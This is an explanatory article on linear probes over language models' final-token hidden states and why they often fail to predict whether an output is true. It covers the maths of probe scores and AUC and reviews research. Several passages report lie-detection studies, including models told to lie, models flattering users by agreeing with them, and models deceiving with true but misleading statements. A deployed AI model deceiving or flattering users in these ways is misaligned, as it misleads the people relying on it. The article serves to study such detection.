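# Linear probes on final-token hidden states: why they can fail to predict whether a model's output is true

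## What a final-token probe is and why people build one

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is to follow a given text. In doing so, it produces large arrays of intermediate numbers called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those activations to estimate something about the text, such as whether an answer is correct. A final-token probe uses only the activations at the last token of the response, which is often a full stop or the special stop token that ends the model's turn.

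People build these probes because language models state falsehoods as fluently and confidently as truths, so readers can't easily tell from the wording whether an answer is true. If the model's activations separate true answers from false ones better than the wording does, a probe could flag a wrong answer before anyone acts on it. Researchers define "truthful" in several ways; for now, a response counts as true if whoever labelled the data marked it correct.

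### How a hidden state arises

The model first turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, usually 12 to 96 or more, according to *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream, and whatever a layer adds to it stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

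A hidden state is the value of the residual stream at one token position after one layer. A 200-token response in a 32-layer model therefore has 6,400 hidden states, and someone building a probe has to choose one or decide how to combine several.

Most of the arithmetic inside a layer treats each position separately. The exception is attention, which moves information from one position to another. In the simplified form that Jurafsky and Martin give, the output of attention at position i is

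aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, summed over all positions j ≤ i.

Here xⱼ is the vector at position j, and αᵢⱼ is a weight that grows with the similarity between the vectors at i and j. The weights for a given i add up to one. The full version first passes the vectors through learned matrices and computes many such sums in parallel. The important part for probing is the condition j ≤ i, which means that each position draws only on itself and the positions before it. This is called causal attention, and it suits a program that predicts the next token, because that token doesn't exist yet.

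In the sentence "The city of Paris is in France," the hidden states at "Paris" would be the same if the sentence ended with "Peru" instead. A hidden state can depend on whether the sentence is true only from the country's name onward, and at the full stop, attention covers the whole sentence. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) probes the final position on the grounds that causal attention ensures it has aggregated information from the entire input. That is slightly overstated. Causal attention gives the last position access to everything earlier, but how much information reaches it depends on the model's weights, which are trained to improve next-token prediction, not to store a summary for a probe to read.

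### The probe as a formula

Write h for the hidden state at the final token after some chosen layer. A logistic regression probe computes a score s and turns it into a probability p:

s = w · h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The dot product w · h multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w and adds up the results. Suppose h has three entries instead of 4,096, with w = (0.5, −1, 2), h = (2, 1, 0.5) and b = 0. Then s = 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and p is about 0.73. A score of 0 gives p = 0.5, and a score of −1 gives about 0.27.

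The learned vector w, called the probe direction, is like an arrow in a 4,096-dimensional space, and s measures how far along the arrow a hidden state lies. The probe is linear because the points where s = 0 form a flat boundary between "probably true" and "probably false".

To find w and b, the researcher collects N responses with their hidden states and gives each a label y, +1 for true and −1 for false. In the version that Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, use, a standard program then searches for the w and b that make this quantity as small as possible:

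(1/N) Σ log(1 + e^(−y·s)) + (λ/2) ‖w‖²

A true response with a score of 3 adds about 0.05 to the sum in the first term, while a false response with the same score adds about 3.05, so the search pushes the two groups to opposite sides of the boundary. The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. Small variations are common. For example, Poulis and colleagues subtract the average training hidden state from every h and then drop b. Training the probe does not change the language model.

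### Scoring a probe

The usual measure of a probe is its AUC: the chance that a randomly chosen true response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. For a small dataset one can count it by hand. Suppose a probe assigns 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to three true responses, and 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 to three false ones. That makes nine pairs of one true and one false response:

| | False, 0.7 | False, 0.4 | False, 0.2 |
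|---|---|---|---|
| **True, 0.9** | right order | right order | right order |
| **True, 0.6** | wrong order | right order | right order |
| **True, 0.3** | wrong order | wrong order | right order |

Six of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 6/9, or about 0.67. A tied pair would count as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair backwards, so its scores still carry information.

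AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC), so some papers write AUROC instead. It plots the share of true responses above a cut-off against the share of false responses above it, as the cut-off moves. The area under it equals the pair count. *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, a guide to the measure for clinical diagnosis, credits Hanley and McNeil with showing in 1982 that the AUC is equivalent to the Wilcoxon statistic, which compares two groups by rank.

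AUC has an advantage over accuracy when the classes are uneven. If 90 of 100 responses are true, a classifier that labels everything true is 90% accurate, yet its AUC is 0.5. But AUC doesn't measure whether the cut-off is a good one. Halving all six scores in the example leaves the ranking unchanged, so the AUC is still 0.67, but every response falls below 0.5 and a user who kept that cut-off would reject them all.

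### Three tests of rising difficulty

An AUC is hard to interpret without knowing which responses it was computed on. In cross-validation, the researcher splits a single dataset into parts, trains a probe on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has been tested. With 100 responses and five equal parts, each response is scored by a probe trained on 80 others. This rules out plain memorisation of the test item. But nearly everything else stays the same between training and testing, including the model, the person or program that wrote the prompts, the mix of subjects, and the labellers' habits.

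How much stays the same between training and testing also depends on how the data are split. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) holds out one whole topic at a time, so a classifier tested on statements about cities has trained on none. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses the same kind of classifier but pools the topics and splits the statements at random, which normally puts statements about cities in both the training and test sets. Both procedures are called cross-validation, but the random split is an easier test.

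A fresh-prompt test keeps w and b fixed. The same model answers new prompts of the same kind, and the same procedure labels the answers. Only the batch changes, and with it anything that happened to correlate with correctness in the old batch, such as a run of easy questions on one subject or a tendency for wrong answers to be longer.

Cross-task transfer also uses a frozen probe but changes the task as well. Poulis and colleagues train a probe on sentences like the one about Paris, then apply it to other tasks, including equations such as "37 + 15 = 52". Little stays the same besides the model, the layer and the choice of token.

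The test a probe needs to pass depends on its intended use. If it will monitor answers to only one narrow kind of question, a good result on new prompts of that kind may be enough. Calling w the direction of truth in a model is a claim about all tasks, and only testing whether the probe transfers to other tasks can support or undermine it.

### From false statements to a "truth direction"

Azaria and Mitchell argued that a model that predicts continuations well should carry some internal trace of whether the preceding sentence was true, because truth affects what is likely to come next. "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a remark that people used to believe this, and "The Earth orbits the sun" by something about the other planets. They also offered an explanation for why a model would produce a statement that its own activations indicate is false. The model writes one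 token at a time and cannot go back. For example, after starting with "Pluto is the smallest", GPT-4 wrote "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is wrong, although a correct ending existed. On this account, the evidence of error may appear only once the sentence is complete, which is a reason to probe the end of the sentence.

They assembled 6,084 short statements on six topics. Most came from tables of facts, with false statements made by substituting a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They ran the statements through two models of about seven billion parameters each, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b, and recorded the activations at the final word of each statement. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it was not a linear probe. On topics absent from its training data, it averaged 71% accuracy with OPT and 83% with LLaMA2 using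 activations from each model's best layer (guessing gives 50%). OPT scored about 54% when given a few labelled examples and asked directly whether a statement was true.

In that experiment the models only processed text that someone else had written. The harder case was a set of 245 sentences that OPT had generated itself, of which human judges rated just under half true. The AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.76 depending on the layer, but accuracy at the usual cut-off of 0.5 was only 56% to 64%, because the classifier labelled about 70% of the sentences true. When Azaria and Mitchell used some of the sentences to choose a new cut-off, it averaged between 0.81 and 0.91, and accuracy on the rest rose to between 65% and 71%, so the classifier's ranking of sentences carried over to the model's own writing better than the original cut-off did.

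Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, asked whether a single direction in a model's hidden states could separate true statements from false ones. They credit Burns and colleagues and Li and colleagues with earlier linear probes for this purpose, and added a careful search for where in the model to look, using very simple statements. They gave models from Meta's LLaMA-2 family a prompt ending "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and a twin prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Then they copied one hidden state at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far the output moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Copying had a large effect at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, as one would expect, but also at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. They went on to study the hidden states there, in a middle layer.

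Even a crude probe worked at that position. Their "mass-mean" probe subtracts the average hidden state of the false statements from the average for the true ones and uses the difference as w. In the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on comparisons between numbers were more than 95% accurate on Spanish-to-English word translations with every fitting method they used. When they added a mass-mean direction from plain and negated statements about cities to the hidden states of false translations in the 13-billion-parameter model, the output moved 85% of the way to its usual value for true ones. This is stronger evidence than classification accuracy because a direction that only correlates with truth in the data need not affect the output.

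The "truth direction" sometimes depended on the type of statement and the size of the model. In the 13-billion-parameter model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false along opposite directions. The two directions lined up only in the 70-billion-parameter model. The final token in these experiments was the end of a statement given to the model, not the end of a response the model had written.

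*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) described a possible mechanism, using a one-layer toy model trained on text in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts. With longer training, it learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions. This is close to what Azaria and Mitchell had guessed, though a toy model shows only that the process can happen.

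### The hope of a cheap check

Researchers soon extended the method from given statements to models' own answers, and several groups reported that plain logistic regression did about as well as Azaria and Mitchell's neural network. Azizian and colleagues, who review that work and fit their own probes at the stop token of the response, note that researchers increasingly study such linear directions as a "cheap and effective proxy" for a model's uncertainty. A probe certainly takes little computation. The model has already computed the hidden state by the time a response ends, so a probe on Llama-3.1-8B needs only 4,096 more multiplications. Generating one token takes around eight billion, roughly one per parameter, and methods that sample several answers and compare them must repeat that computation many times.

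Azaria and Mitchell imagined a classifier running alongside the model, so that the system could flag a suspect sentence for the user or delete it and write another. Researchers still use their method. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces how knowledge gets from training data into a model's behaviour, applies it to multiple-choice questions. It joins the question to each of the four options, feeds the final-token hidden state to a classifier, and picks the option with the highest score.

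In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) fitted a linear final-token probe to 100 answers about French cooking, with a cross-validation AUC of 0.683, slightly better than the six pairs out of nine in the example above. On the same model's answers to 193 newly written prompts, the AUC was at best 0.516, about chance.

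## How a linear probe's score can break: the arithmetic

When a probe's AUC falls to chance on newly written prompts, as Sadasivan's did, the AUC alone doesn't show which of two causes is responsible. The true and false answers may no longer differ on average along the probe direction, or they may differ as much as before but vary so much for unrelated reasons that the difference is hard to detect. A formula from classical statistics can distinguish these cases by assuming that the scores in each class follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true for language models.

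### Deriving the formula

Let δ be the average hidden state of the true responses in the batch being scored minus the average hidden state of the false ones, so that δ points from the false average to the true average. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the hidden states within each class, which records how much each entry varies and how much each pair of entries varies together. For now, we assume that both classes have the same Σ.

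Since the probe's score is s = w·h + b, true responses score w·δ higher than false ones on average. Within each class, the variance of the scores is wᵀΣw.

The AUC is the chance that a random true response outscores a random false one, so subtract the second score from the first. The constant b cancels. The difference has an average of w·δ and a variance of 2wᵀΣw, because the variances of two independent quantities add up. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), so does the difference, and the chance that it is above zero is

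AUC = Φ( w·δ / √(2 wᵀΣw) )

Here Φ(z) is the normal cumulative distribution, the share of a standard bell curve's area that lies below z. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84, and Φ(−1) is about 0.16. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) gives this proof for language-model probes and calls the result textbook material.

Suppose a hidden state has only two entries, which vary independently, each with variance 1. If w = (1, 1) and δ = (2, 1), then w·δ = 3 and wᵀΣw = 2, so the AUC is Φ(3/√4) = Φ(1.5), or about 0.93.

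The direction w comes from the old data, while δ and Σ describe the data the probe is scoring now. The probe's AUC can therefore fall even though neither the probe nor the model has changed.

### Collapse, inversion and threshold shift

The AUC collapses to about 0.5 when the fraction inside Φ is close to zero, as it is when w is at right angles to the new δ. In the two-entry example, if the new batch has δ = (1, −1), then w·δ = 0 and the AUC is exactly 0.5, although a probe with w = (1, −1) would reach 0.84 on the same batch. If δ is zero, the average hidden states of true and false responses are the same, and under this model no linear probe can do better than chance.

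The fraction also shrinks when the variance along w grows, but with w·δ fixed, the variance would have to rise about 170-fold to bring an AUC of 0.95 down to 0.55. Much smaller increases can still cause partial losses. Suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.95 on each of two subjects, but every score is shifted up by three standard deviations on one subject and down by three on the other. If half the batch comes from each subject, the AUC for the whole batch is only 0.73, because many false responses on the first subject outscore true responses on the second. *On protocols and measures for the validation of supervised methods* (Schrynemackers, Küffner and Geurts, 2013) warns of a similar problem in cross-validation: merging scores from different folds into one ranking assumes that the separately trained classifiers score on comparable scales.

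An inversion, an AUC reliably below 0.5, means that w·δ has become negative. With δ = (−2, −1), the example probe has an AUC of 0.07. Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" and "smaller than" statements had roughly this geometry in the 13-billion-parameter model. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) measured a clear case in Llama-3.3-70B, using hidden states averaged over the response. They told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so true statements broke the instruction and counted as lies. A probe trained on those labels had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. Reversing the sign of w would turn 0.28 into 0.72, but only labels from the new data would show that the sign was wrong.

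A threshold shift happens when every hidden state moves by the same vector, whether the response is true or false. Both class averages move together, so δ and the AUC stay the same. The scores all move by the same amount, which leaves the old cut-off in the wrong place. Suppose the class averages are 2.33 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of 0.95, and the cut-off lies halfway between them. With equal numbers of true and false responses, the probe is 88% accurate. If all scores drop by two standard deviations, the AUC is still 0.95, but accuracy falls to 60% because only a fifth of the true responses still pass.

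Real shifts are rarely this clean. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, had a language model rewrite 500 medical exam questions, with right and wrong answers, in four styles. They trained probes on the textbook style, at the last token of the prompt, and tested them on all four:

| Style (Llama-3-8B) | Best cut-off | AUC | Accuracy at 0.5 | Accuracy at best cut-off |
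|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.64 | 0.81 | 74% | 77% |
| Patient | 0.97 | 0.73 | 65% | 68% |
| Clinical note | 1.00 | 0.68 | 60% | 65% |
| Colloquial | 0.04 | 0.70 | 63% | 68% |

Mishra and colleagues conclude that a change of style alters the score scale but preserves the ranking. The cut-off moved a long way, but correcting it recovers only three to six percentage points of accuracy in the new styles. Most of the accuracy lost relative to the textbook style comes from poorer ranking. Mishra and colleagues also chose the best layer separately for each style, so some of these cut-offs may belong to different probes.

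### How close the probe is to the best direction

A low AUC can mean that the new data are hard to separate, or that this probe separates them badly. Comparing the probe with the best possible direction distinguishes the two cases. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte show that this direction is v = Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which responses of the same class vary a lot. Along v, the class averages are D = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) standard deviations apart.

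For any probe direction w, define

c = wᵀΣv / ( √(wᵀΣw) · √(vᵀΣv) )

Without the Σ's, this would be the ordinary cosine of the angle between w and v. With them, it is a covariance-weighted cosine, in which a disagreement between w and v matters more if the hidden states vary a lot in that direction. It still lies between −1 and 1. Since Σv = δ and vᵀΣv = D², the formula becomes

AUC = Φ(c·D / √2)

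With D = 2.33, the results are:

| c | AUC | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | the probe matches the best direction |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | weak but above chance |
| 0 | 0.50 | collapse |
| −0.5 | 0.21 | inversion |

An AUC of 0.69 could also come from a perfectly aligned probe (c = 1) on data with a D of only 0.7. Training a second probe on part of the new data and testing it on the rest can help distinguish the two cases. If the second probe gets 0.95, the old probe's c is about 0.3, the ratio of Φ⁻¹(0.69) = 0.50 to Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.64. If the second probe also has a low AUC, the new data may have little linear signal, or there may be too few examples to find it.

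Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUC of about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with the user. Probes trained on that kind of lying scored above 0.95. On the Gaussian model, c was therefore at most about 0.08 for the first probes. The hidden states separated honest answers from lies, but along a direction almost at right angles to the first probes.

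The ordinary angle between two directions can be a poor guide to c. Suppose the two entries of a hidden state have variances of 1 and 100, and only the first differs between true and false responses. A probe with w = (1, 0.2) is only 11° from the best direction, (1, 0), but the second entry adds so much noise that c is 0.45. With D = 2.33, this lowers the AUC from 0.95 to 0.77.

The angle can also overstate how much a probe's performance drops. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four models, then applied them unchanged to versions further trained on a reasoning model's outputs. In those versions, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by roughly 31° to 35°. Rotation alone would have reduced the class separation along the old probes to 0.82 to 0.86 of its original value,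 the cosine of the angle. The probes kept 0.88 to 0.98, and no AUC changed by more than about 0.01. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found that a quantity closely related to c predicts how probes transfer between truthfulness datasets much better than the ordinary cosine does.

### Precision and accuracy depend on the positive rate

The AUC formula has no term for the positive rate, here the share of responses that are true. Accuracy and precision (the share of responses above the cut-off that are true) do depend on it. If a share π of all responses is true, and the cut-off lets through a share t of the true responses and f of the false ones, then

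precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

accuracy = πt + (1 − π)(1 − f)

Suppose a probe gives four true responses the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and four false ones 0.75, 0.65, 0.3 and 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, all the true responses pass and so do half the false ones. Now include every false response three times, a device that Schrynemackers and colleagues use to make the same point, or every true response three times:

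| Batch | Positive rate | Precision | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 true, 4 false | 50% | 4/6 = 0.67 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 13/16 = 0.81 |
| 4 true, 12 false | 25% | 4/10 = 0.40 | 10/16 = 0.63 | 39/48 = 0.81 |
| 12 true, 4 false | 75% | 12/14 = 0.86 | 14/16 = 0.88 | 39/48 = 0.81 |

Accuracy changes here because the cut-off classifies true responses correctly more often than false ones. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give an example in which a classifier gets 60% of each class right. When the positives go from 10 in 20 to 5 in 20, accuracy stays at 0.6, but precision falls from 0.6 to 0.33. They argue that ROC plots can mislead readers when positives are rare. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) rejects the common complaint that the AUC is too optimistic in such cases, on the grounds that its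 meaning as a probability doesn't depend on the balance of classes. These positions are compatible because the AUC describes how well a probe ranks responses, while someone who acts on every response above a cut-off also needs to know how many of those decisions will be wrong.

The positive rate also affects a probe's probabilities, because the b that logistic regression learns depends on the positive rate in the training data. If half the training responses were true but only one in ten new ones is, b should be lower by ln 9, or about 2.2, even if the distribution of hidden states within each class is unchanged.

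In practice, the positive rate seldom changes alone. A batch with fewer correct answers often has harder questions, for which δ and Σ may also differ. A lower positive rate can't explain a collapse in the AUC, but the change that lowered it might. The measured AUC is also less stable when a class is very small. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) found that the AUC stayed mostly flat as the positive rate changed, with minor fluctuations when positives were extremely rare.

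### Where the model stops fitting

Real activations are not Gaussian, but the formula needs only the scores along w to be roughly normal within each class. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte checked this condition on three models and 24 datasets, again with averaged hidden states. About 73% of the values for skewness (lopsidedness) were within 0.5 of zero, and 79% of those for kurtosis (heaviness of the tails) were within 1. Most of the worst exceptions came from the dataset in which the model lies to agree with the user. Averaging over many tokens tends to smooth out irregularities, so the scores of single final tokens may be further from normal.

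When the scores are far from normally distributed, the formula can be badly wrong. Suppose every false response scores 0, while nine out of ten true responses score 1 and the tenth scores −9. Both classes average 0, so the formula gives 0.5, but the true response scores higher in 90% of true-false pairs. Batches that mix subjects cause smaller errors. For the two-subject batch described earlier, the formula gives 0.70 instead of 0.73 because the scores in each class form two humps.

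D is also hard to measure. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte estimated it at above 20 for every dataset, and at a D of 20 even a c of 0.1 would give an AUC of 0.92. Their estimates are probably inflated. One dataset had only 371 examples, and they used half of them, while a hidden state in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 entries. With so few examples, some direction almost always separates the training data nearly perfectly by chance. The D of 2.33 used here is just the value that gives a perfectly aligned probe an AUC of 0.95.

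The two classes may also have different covariances, but this is easier to correct. The variance of the difference between two scores, one from each class, is the sum of the classes' score variances, so the formula still holds if Σ is the average of the two covariance matrices. The best direction changes accordingly, a result that *Combining Biomarkers to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy in Detecting Diseases With Group‐Tested Data* credits to Su and Liu. But the best cut-off may no longer be halfway between the averages, and the best boundary may not be flat. In the extreme case, true and false responses have the same average hidden state, but the false ones are more spread out. Every linear probe then has an AUC of 0.5, although a classifier that measured distance from the average could still tell many of them apart.

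## Deciding what the probe is to predict

Papers use "truthfulness" for at least four different things, and a probe needs different labels for each. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney", the answer is wrong, because the capital is Canberra. Whether the model lied depends on what it answers when the prompt gives it no incentive to mislead. If it had written "I think it's Sydney, but please check", the answer would still be wrong, but a judge looking for hedging would label it differently.

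| Target | Example | Label it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of a statement the model reads | "Tripoli is a city in Libya" | A reliable table of facts |
| Correctness of an answer the model wrote | "Sydney" | A comparison with a reference answer |
| Whether the model believes what it says | "Sydney", from a model that normally answers "Canberra" | Evidence of what the model answers otherwise |
| Whether a response shows some behaviour | "I think it's Sydney, but please check" | A written rule, and a person or model to apply it |

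A probe that predicts one target well may fail on another. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, retested earlier findings about true and false statements on two open models. They confirmed the findings only in part, and found that generalising to text written by a model remained difficult. One likely reason is that swapping table entries often produces absurd false statements, while a model's own mistakes are statements to which it assigned enough probability to generate them.

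Belief is the hardest of the four to label. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a working definition in which a reply is a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right. This uses the model's usual answer as a proxy for its belief. Cooney (2026) argues in *Did you lie?* that testing a lie detector requires models with verified beliefs. Lying is also narrower than deceiving. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false. For example, if a buyer asks whether a car has been in an accident and the seller truthfully replies that it passed inspection last month, even a perfect detector of false statements wouldn't flag the reply.

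### Why correctness may not be readable

Whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as the answer, and the model need not represent correctness in its hidden states. For example, if a city's mayor is replaced after the training data ends, the model's answer to "Who is the mayor?" becomes wrong, but its hidden states stay the same, so no probe could detect the change. Refusal is different because the model produces it, so something in the model's computation must differ between refusing and answering.

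*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) makes this argument and offers some evidence for it. Kazei put 784 factual questions to the open model Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 235 correctly, refused 147 and got 402 wrong. The probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. To measure what the hidden state added, Kazei compared the probes with the best of several classifiers trained on features of the question, such as its words, topic and expected difficulty. The probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than that classifier at telling refusals from wrong answers. It was only 2.4 points more accurate at predicting correctness, which is no more than the variation between cross-validation folds, and on questions about obscure facts it was 2.5 points less accurate.

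Kazei then added the refusal direction to the hidden state on 30 questions the model had answered wrongly. At the largest dose, every response opened like a refusal, compared with 10% before, though only 30% went on to refuse. Adding the correctness direction had no comparable effect. The tokens that the refusal direction promoted most were all versions of "as", the first word of the model's stock phrase "As of my knowledge cutoff". The probe may therefore have detected a choice of opening words rather than a broader decision to refuse. Probes for hedging or self-checking could have the same limitation.

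Some models may still represent correctness. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, Kazei's correctness probe beat the question-based classifiers by 24.9 points with Llama-3.2-3B and by 4.4 points with Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei notes that Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. Such training could make an internal signal of likely error useful, although the comparison doesn't establish that it caused the larger gap.

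When a correctness probe works, it may be detecting how familiar the model is with the subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divides false outputs into those with no basis in what the model learned and those driven by misleading associations. Answering "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital would be an error of the second kind, since Sydney is the city most often linked with Australia. Such errors arise through much the same internal process as correct recall, and the paper concludes that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether the output is true. Such a probe would therefore detect guesses but miss confident errors that come from misleading associations.

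*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) gives a more optimistic account, reporting two truthfulness signals. One depends on information flowing from the question to the answer, mostly when the model has the relevant knowledge. The other draws on the generated answer itself, mostly when the model lacks that knowledge. In both accounts the signal depends on what the model knows, so a probe's AUC can change with the mix of questions even if their format stays the same.

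### What a probe learns from true and false sentences

Even for statements that the model only reads, high accuracy doesn't show that a probe detects truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that the problem starts with the labels. A researcher needs sentences whose truth the model is in a position to know and that people can label without dispute. That rules out "France is hexagonal" and most claims about the minimum wage. Among the remaining sentences, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being commonly believed, being easy to verify online, or being true and containing no negation. A probe that detects any of these would score about as well as one that detects truth.

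Adding new kinds of sentences can break some of these coincidences, and Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negated sentences. But Levinstein and Herrmann argue that no researcher can remove every coincidence and still label the data reliably. For example, a set of popular misconceptions can separate truth from common belief, but the labels in any dataset still match what its labellers accept as true. This matters because people want to use probes on sentences whose truth they don't know.

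Doing without labels doesn't solve the problem. A method from Burns and colleagues, called contrast-consistent search, trains a probe to give a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to one, and to avoid values near 0.5. Truth satisfies this condition, but so do many other properties. For any property P,

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters, the probes met the condition almost perfectly but were only 50% to 57% accurate. At one layer, the probe had learned to detect negation, with an average output of 0.990 for plain sentences and 0.012 for negated ones.

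Levinstein and Herrmann also question whether an accurate probe reveals what the model believes. A forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices could be right every time by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the forecasts would not be the uncle's beliefs. Similarly, training adjusts a probe to match the labels, so the probe may produce a judgement that plays no part in how the model works. They follow the philosopher Harding in requiring that the model also use the information to produce its output. Marks and Tegmark's experiment, in which adding a truth direction changed the model's answers, is evidence of such use.

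Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a model trained only to predict the next word could still track truth, which some sceptics say is impossible. Accurate beliefs about companies help an investor who cares only about profit, and tracking truth could likewise help a model predict text. In a toy model built by Ravfogel and colleagues, separating true from false did lower prediction error. This is a good reply to the sceptics, but it doesn't solve the labelling problem, because a model could also predict text better by tracking what the writer probably believes.

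In a follow-up, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for a belief-like representation. It should be accurate on facts the model can be expected to know, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and used by the model. They say a direction whose sign flips between subjects, as in Marks and Tegmark's 13-billion-parameter model, fails the uniformity requirement.

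### When the probe and the output disagree

If a probe rates a statement false and the model affirms it, it's tempting to conclude that the model knew better. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined how often disagreements look like this in two models that are now old, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared the probability each model gave to an answer with the output of a linear probe on the final hidden state of the question and answer together. Their three datasets covered yes-or-no search questions (BoolQ), school science (SciQ) and factual claims (CREAK):

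| Accuracy with GPT-J | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average of the two | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

Liu and colleagues distinguished three kinds of disagreement between the model and the probe. In "confabulation", the model is confidently wrong while the probe is uncertain. In "deception", both are confident but only the probe is right. Liu and colleagues don't claim that this shows intent. In "heterogeneity", the model and the probe each do better on different questions, so averaging the two can help.

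Only CREAK had a substantial number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors there. CREAK was also the dataset on which the models' answers were close to chance, and Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt would probably change the results. Most of the other disagreements arose because either the probe or the model was uncertain. The probe was more accurate partly because it had been trained on labelled examples, unlike the models. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs, its answers became more accurate than the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. A gap between probe and output is therefore weak evidence that a model believes something it doesn't say.

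### Statements the model knows nothing about

Labelling every statement true or false also assumes that the model has information about each one. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training has no basis for judging it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested probes on such cases by inventing things no model could have learned about, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A program generated the names from letter sequences found in real ones. The city dataset had 2,768 true statements, 2,732 false ones and 1,752 about invented places. Two other datasets covered medicines and word meanings. The tests used 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

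Three of the probes were trained only on true and false statements, using the last token. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let them abstain by using held-out examples to determine which scores supported exactly one label, and counting any other score as "neither". These probes still often classified statements about invented things as confidently true or false. Probes trained on all three classes (true, false and neither) did considerably better. A user therefore can't tell from a two-class probe's high score whether the model has any relevant knowledge.

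Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that models don't encode true and false as opposites. They trained one probe to separate true statements from all others and another to separate false statements from all others. They compared the two probes' directions using effective rank, which is 1 if the directions lie on a single line and 2 if they are at right angles. Their best method gave 1.93. But each probe also had to exclude statements about invented things, which could move the two directions off a single line even if true and false were opposites. Invented names are also a limited test of ignorance, because a three-class probe might just detect unfamiliar words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call for further validation on more natural examples.

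### How wrong labels change the AUC

Whatever the target, some labels will be wrong. Suppose the classes are balanced and a share e of the labels is flipped at random. The measured AUC compares a response labelled positive with one labelled negative, and there are three possibilities:

- Both labels are right, with probability (1 − e)². The probe ranks the pair correctly with probability AUC.
- Both are wrong, with probability e². The pair is reversed, so the probability is 1 − AUC.
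- One is wrong, with probability 2e(1 − e). Both responses really belong to the same class, so the probability is 0.5.

Adding these up gives

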